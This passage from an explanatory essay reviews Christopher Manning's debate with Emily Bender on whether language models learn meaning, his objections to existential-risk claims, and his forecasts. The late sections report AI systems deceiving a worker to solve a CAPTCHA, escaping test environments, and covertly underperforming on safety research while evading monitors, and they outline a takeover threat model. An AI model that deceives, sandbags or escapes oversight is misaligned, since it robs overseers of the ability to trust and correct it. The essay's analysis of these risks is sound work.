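These findings are evidence against Manning's description of children. They are much weaker evidence about machines, although Bender and Koller conclude that "we should not expect machines to do so either". The Mandarin result weakens that inference. Telling the sounds of a language apart is a matter of form, and the infants couldn't learn even that from a recording. Bender and Koller agree that language models learn form from exposure alone. If infants' limits in learning form don't apply to machines, their limits in learning meaning may not either.

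Bender and Manning then disagreed about what matters in communication. Bender invoked Wittgenstein and described conversation as at least two people working together, with joint attention, to agree on what one of them has communicated. Manning accepted that faces and tilted heads convey something, but called the added information "marginal". He has a point about adults, who communicate well by letter and telephone. But Bender's claim was mainly about the shared work of guessing what someone means, which people also do when they read a letter. And a toddler who is still learning what "dog" refers to gets important information from seeing where an adult is looking.

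Near the end, they discussed what the technology is for. Bender saw "too much effort trying to create autonomous machines" and wanted useful tools for people instead. Neither theory of meaning resolves this question, since someone could agree with Manning that models learn meaning and still prefer tools to autonomous agents.

The field was also divided. In the survey that year, 51% of researchers said that a model trained only on text could understand language, and 67% said so of models that also learn from other kinds of data, such as images, as Moore reports. So a sizeable minority, like Bender and Koller, thought the answer depended on the kind of data.

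### What *New York* magazine reported

Weil's profile brought the dispute to a general audience in March 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. Weil, who interviewed Manning that February, calls him Bender's "current nemesis". He described the view that words get their meaning from things in the world as a "standard 20th-century philosophy-of-language position" and called it narrow but not completely invalid. He wanted "a broader sense of meaning". When Weil asked how he defined meaning, he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult."

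Two of Weil's statements about Manning are wrong. She writes that he believes language "doesn't need to refer to anything outside itself". His essay includes "objects in the world" among the things a word can be connected to, and its first example is a person who has held a shehnai. He denies only that a word needs such links to have any meaning. Weil also says that he proposed the term "distributional semantics" in a recent paper. In the essay he uses it as the existing name of an approach and refers readers to a 2016 introduction by Gemma Boleda and Aurélie Herbelot. The definition she quotes as his, that a word's meaning is a description of its contexts, is his summary of that approach. He gives his own definition a few sentences later.

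Manning weakened his case for the models in the interview by saying that it "isn't a very formal argument" and that "it just hits you". Bender's main warning is that people can't help imagining a mind behind fluent text, so on her account a system that understands nothing would be expected to give people the same feeling. The essay at least offers premises that a reader can examine.

Weil also points out that Manning is "invested in the project, literally", through his venture fund, whereas Bender has no financial stake. His fund gains if companies build these systems, which is a good reason to be careful with his opinions on whether they should and how fast. His investments have little bearing on whether connections between words amount to meaning, because that argument is in print and its weak points, such as the thesaurus problem, would be the same without them.

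The profile also discussed the phrase "stochastic parrot." Four days after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender told Weil that people who say this want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they lower their estimate of human beings to match. Manning's position doesn't require Altman's comparison, because a model could learn part of what words mean even if people were nothing like language models.

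### What text reveals about the world

Experiments can test the premise that text carries too little information about the world outside it, though they can't decide between two definitions. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this premise in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 small grids made of text characters, with labels such as "left" for the position of a marked cell. They then tested the models on new grids, some of which required related words missing from the examples, such as "right". They did the same with colour names and numerical colour codes. The smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 learned the words it was shown and extended the pattern to several others. It had evidently learned from text how the words in each group relate to one another, so it needed only a few examples to connect much of the group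 to the grid or the colour codes.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the names of nearly 40,000 places to Llama 2, a family of models trained on text, and fitted a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal state. With the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in location among places left out of the fitting. The predictions got worse when they left out whole countries, which suggests that part of the probe's success came from learning roughly where each country lies.

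*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that vectors from models trained on text and models trained on images have much the same structure, so that a simple linear transformation can line them up. It applies this to the octopus and concludes that statistical patterns in text "can encode implicit grounding". This bears on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a model receives English text and a large pile of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call the test ridiculous because the training data doesn't link the words to the pictures. If the two sets of vectors have a similar structure, part of that link may be recoverable.

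Bender has a reply to all three studies, which is that people supplied the connection to the world: Patel and Pavlick wrote the labelled examples, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their probe to real coordinates, and researchers usually find a linear transformation from matched pairs, such as the word "dog" and pictures of dogs. In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller grant that models learn "some reflection of meaning" but say that the models' internal representations lack an interpretation. That fairly describes Llama 2's map before the probe was fitted. But a map that needs only a little outside help to become readable must already contain most of the information, and the octopus story suggests that text contains hardly any. These results show that the reflection is far more detailed than Bender and Koller suggested in 2020, though they don't affect their definition of meaning.

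### Bender's position since 2024

Bender was just as firm in a 2024 lecture, *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, where she said that the models' lack of understanding is "obvious" once one accepts two points from linguistics: that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that people use it as a joint activity. The conclusion is less certain than she claims. Manning accepts that language pairs forms with meanings but disputes what the meanings are.

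In March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence and open access to the data behind it. She said a model's answer to a test question may look like reasoning but shows only how closely the system models its training data. Her demand for open data is reasonable, since if a model's maker won't reveal its training data, nobody can rule out that the data included the test question. Bubeck, who was defending the models, agreed that benchmarks don't show understanding, and thought people could judge understanding only by questioning a system at length.

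A month later, in her Illinois lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2025) summarized her view as "The meaning is not in the text." In an example shown as text on a slide, A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, and B answers, "I didn't say that." Knowledge of English gives the conventional meaning of "yes", but what B has committed himself to, and what A may conclude from it, depend on common sense and the rest of the conversation. The example shows that meaning goes beyond the dictionary, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn to make such inferences.

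Her most recent statement is an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026; preprint dated January). In a footnote she offers an alternative to the claim that language models reason: the system models the distribution of word forms and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. She adds that claims about a system's capabilities remain unsupported without a theory of how it produces its correct answers. Studies of models' internal workings, such as the one that traced the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin, are attempts to provide such a theory. Her alternative also assumes that a system can't both predict words and reason. A model is trained to output likely next words, and reasoning might be one of the ways it does so, just as a calculator adds numbers by switching currents on and off.

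## His objections to existential-risk claims, and his forecasts

Bender and Manning do agree that AI is not about to wipe out humanity. Manning has argued this more briefly than his position on meaning, in interviews, slides and a social media post between 2023 and 2025.

### Why he thought nobody could slow AI down

His February 2023 interview with Weil was about whether to slow down language technology, not about extinction. Manning opposed slowing it down and thought doing so was impossible anyway. If his side held back, he argued, others who "feel less morally bound" would do it worse. He raised the comparison with nuclear weapons himself. Governments can "bottle it up" because few people know how to build the weapons and the plants are large, and he thought the same approach had worked fairly well for gene editing. AI needs no such plant, since someone who wants to produce disinformation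 can buy eight gaming graphics cards at about $1,000 each and a $4,000 computer, for about $12,000 in total.

That sum is plausible for running or adapting a model that someone else has trained, but training a leading model costs far more. In *Large Language Models in 2025*, the slides for a February keynote, Manning (2025) reported that training Meta's Llama 3.1 took about two months on 16,000 specialised chips and cost some $25 million, roughly 2,000 times the price of his home-made system. People who warn of extinction worry mainly about the most capable models, and a government can find a building with 16,000 chips in it. Manning himself predicted in his 2022 essay that these models would be few and expensive to train, which should make them easier to regulate. But no government can recall a model once its developer has put it online for anyone to download, so controls would have to come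 before release.

His argument about competitors is stronger. In the 2025 slides, he cited R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that the leading US companies were at most six months ahead. He concluded that US policy alone can't determine how AI develops. That is a good argument against acting alone, but it doesn't rule out an agreement between rivals, like those the United States and the Soviet Union made to limit their nuclear arsenals.

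Manning nevertheless favoured regulation. He told Weil that laws are "the only effective way to constrain human behavior", and he dismissed the companies' talk of responsibility and ethical AI as "just a political position" meant to prevent legislation. He saw "basically no chance of sensible regulation emerging anytime soon" and said China was doing more than the United States. He was right about Congress, which had not passed a general AI law by December 2026. But the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed a law on the most capable models in 2025.

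### The quiet majority

In late May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Manning responded in a social media post, which the computer scientist Andrew Ng paraphrased a week later in his letter *Existential Risk?* (2023). In Ng's words, the field has a "large, quiet majority" that is busy building useful software, does not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd", and believes the risks can be mitigated. Ng was sympathetic and wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

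Surveys partly support Manning. In the 2022 survey of 480 language researchers that split almost evenly on whether text-only models could understand, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, so most respondents from his own field did not agree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 68% of whom thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

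However, between 38% and 51% of the same researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and about 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Even so, an optimist who builds useful software, and so belongs to Manning's majority, can still put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and could have signed the statement.

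By 2026 the worry had spread well beyond a small group. In September, a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon caused what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic, as millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. These odds are personal judgements, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against. An appeal to what most researchers believe relies on the same kind of untested judgement.

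### Distraction, and Bender's different reasons

Ng also cites Bender, who called "AI doomsaying" a distraction from current harms such as discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. According to *Lessons from Chris Manning*, a digest of his public remarks, Manning similarly said in a 2023 interview that attention to a hypothetical AI takeover can distract from social problems that already need work.

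Bender and Manning object to existential-risk claims for different reasons. Bender thinks there is no agent to be afraid of. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter in 2023 that it could hack into any system on the internet, she told Weil that taking this as a threat from a being with ill will was the "Terminator fantasy". She also rejects "AI" as a category. Companies use the term to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", she said in a National Geographic article quoted in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Manning can't use either argument, because he thinks language models understand a good deal, his group trains agents to operate websites, and he invests in AI companies. He needs to show that people can control such systems, or that dangerous ones are a long way off.

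Bender's reason is also weaker than it looks, because a program that picks effective actions could break into a computer network and do the same damage whether or not it understands anything in her sense.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, makes a more developed version of the distraction argument. It says that a "rogue human" using AI is far more likely to do any harm that a rogue AI might do, and will do it much earlier. Manning's disinformation producer with a $12,000 computer is one such rogue human. This is a sensible argument about what to do first. But much of the work of preventing harm is the same in both cases, since a model that can't help a terrorist make a pathogen is also less able to make one on its own.

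In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) cites two early attempts to test whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns. One found that attention and resources for present-day harms grew substantially during the rest of 2023, after the extinction warnings had filled the news, though other events that year may explain the growth. In the other, an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who first read about the dangers of future AI gave more support to addressing present harms. Neither result is conclusive, but both are evidence against the distraction claim.

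The claim also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace many of the quarrels over urgency and resources to how likely people think this is. If escape is nearly impossible, even a little attention to it is wasted, but if it has a one-in-ten chance, present harms are no reason to ignore it.

### The Singapore talk

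Manning gave his fullest treatment of the subject on 23 April 2025, at a workshop in Singapore. Stanford Linguistics' *Manning in Singapore* (2025) gives the talk's title as "Large Model Safety: The Narrow Path between Cavalier Building and Paralyzing Fear". The details of the talk come from one attendee's notes, which may not reproduce his words exactly. His example of cavalier building was a Paris speech in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, promised not to hinder AI innovation. His example of paralysing fear was *AI 2027*, a scenario published that month in which humanity could lose control of AI by the end of 2027.

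He divided the risks into three classes. The first covers problems developers can work on directly, such as harmful requests and confident falsehoods. Attackers can reword and combine their prompts in so many ways that models may never be fully safe. Manning thought this didn't matter much as long as ordinary users rarely saw anything bad, and he preferred controls further downstream. That is reasonable for insults and crude jokes, but much less so for instructions on making a biological weapon, because a single determined user is enough to cause harm.

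The second class is social instability, which he considered the most neglected. As AI gets cheaper, companies use more of it, and people lose jobs faster than they find new ones. Owners of capital meanwhile earn more because machines can replace other inputs. Manning borrowed the formula r > g from the economist Thomas Piketty, under which wealth concentrates among those who already have it when the return on capital (r) exceeds the economy's growth rate (g). He expected unrest, populist uprisings and violence to follow. But AI could raise growth as well as returns, in which case the gap might not widen. Manning had been more hesitant in his February slides, noting that large-scale job loss was hard to predict and that people had been forecasting it for hundreds of years.

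He put "science fiction" or existential risks in the third class. He said the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself so fast that humans lose control of its progress, would not come in this decade or the next, and perhaps never. If it did come, he said, it would take decades.

The talk is his last known public statement on existential risk. He is not known to have taken a position on the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, or on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

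### The comparison with science fiction

In Singapore, Manning apparently objected that scenarios like *AI 2027* repeat old science-fiction plots and exaggerate, since the race to build humanoid robots had not worked out. Häggström had answered both points a year earlier. He argued that a moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920, as GPT-4 would have in 2017, so the resemblance is no evidence either way. He also argued that an AI could act in the physical world without robots if it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. In a test before its release, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

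Events in 2026 have weakened Manning's objection further. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model covertly did worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors mostly failed to detect this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research.

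None of these systems tried to take over the world. OpenAI linked the underperformance to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. But the stories Manning had in mind commonly include software that breaks out of its enclosure or quietly holds back effort from the people in charge of it. Calling a scenario science fiction is therefore no longer much reason to think its early stages won't happen.

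### Control and the pace of progress

Häggström reduces the case for existential risk to three premises:

1. It is possible to build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world.
2. People could build one in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless its makers align its goals with human values, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense.

Häggström defends the first claim by pointing out that evolution produced the human brain through a crude search, which is unlikely to have found the best possible design. The third claim rests on the ideas that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to avoid being switched off, acquire resources and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. He concedes that this is not proven.

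Manning seems to accept the first premise, at least for the long run, so his disagreement is with the other two. On control, he wrote in his February 2025 slides that humanity has "ample experience" controlling things far more powerful than any single person, such as corporations and nation states. He contrasted worries about AI with "the real risks to humanity", such as climate change and pandemics, which he expected AI to play a key part in solving.

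The comparison does show that people can live with powerful entities whose aims differ from theirs. But corporations and states consist of people, who need food and a habitable planet, can refuse orders and can go to prison. An AI system has none of these weaknesses. The record of controlling corporations and states isn't reassuring either. States fought two world wars, and climate change, which Manning himself cites as a real risk, was largely caused by corporations and states that nobody managed to restrain. When control has worked, it has usually been through laws, which he had told Weil were the only effective method. His precedent is therefore a better argument for strict regulation of AI than for confidence about its risks.

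On timing, Manning listed breakthroughs that were still missing in early 2025, including better memory for past events, deliberate reasoning about new problems, better planning and world models, and learning from less data. He also wanted lower power consumption, since a brain runs on about 17 watts and a single AI chip on 700. Lower power use would cut costs, but an inefficient system could still be dangerous if its owner could pay for the electricity.

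The list rests on a distinction Manning drew in his 2024 keynote at the Conference on Language Modeling, where he complained that people confuse being knowledgeable, or being able to do tasks, with being intelligent. He defined intelligence as the ability to learn many different techniques and use them, in ways that suit the context, to solve problems and reach goals in an uncertain and ever-changing world. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined it in 2006 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Manning's definition also requires learning, so it excludes a system that has only memorised a great deal.

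This distinction is useful for studying how minds work, but less useful for assessing risk, because Häggström's first premise is about abilities. A system that learned slowly, from far more data than a child needs, could still be better than any human at hacking or persuasion once trained.

Slow progress doesn't guarantee safety either. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, which is close to what Manning said in Singapore. In September 2026 Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). One expert's change of mind proves little, but Christiano started from Manning's premise about pace and no longer finds it reassuring.

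### How his forecasts have turned out

Manning's essay from early 2022, published months before ChatGPT, ended with forecasts for the coming decade. They were far from obvious at the time, and most have come true. He expected a relatively small number of large models to handle most information processing and to take on new tasks from plain instructions. He said people would use them very widely, and warned that the groups able to build them might gain excessive power. More than a billion people now use AI, and the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

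His main error was expecting the models to continue to lack human-level "careful logical or causal reasoning". An example in his later slides, from an OpenAI model of March 2022, about when the essay appeared, shows why that forecast seemed safe. The model had to work out how many copies of a book must be sold to make a profit if printing costs $1,000 plus $8 a copy and each copy sells for $20. It answered 1,250 when asked directly. When told to work step by step, it correctly found that the number must exceed 83.33, but it got the cost formula wrong on the way and fixed the result by changing numbers without explanation.

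In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November the company released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that one can always get from any corner of a high-dimensional polyhedron to any other along fairly few edges. That proof was also checked in Lean, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* Manning's forecast failed on logical reasoning in under five years. These results also required more than knowledge, since no text contained the proofs. In 2025 Manning described the "thinking" models, which also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers,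 as a third era of the same technology. That weakens the defence that his forecast covered only models trained to predict text. The proofs are weaker evidence about causal reasoning, which he still found lacking in video models in 2026.

Two longer-term forecasts remain open. *Lessons from Chris Manning* reports that in 2023 he called confident predictions that AI would surpass people at almost every task by 2030 "irrational exuberance". He also said there would be no singularity by the end of the 2030s.

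The attendee's notes from Singapore also record a claim that AI coding tools made junior programmers 26% faster but helped senior ones only marginally. The figure may be garbled. In field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers, Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that 26% was the average increase in completed tasks for all developers, with larger gains among the less experienced. Still, the claim fitted the tools of the time. In a trial that the research group METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The claim no longer holds, because by December 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs.
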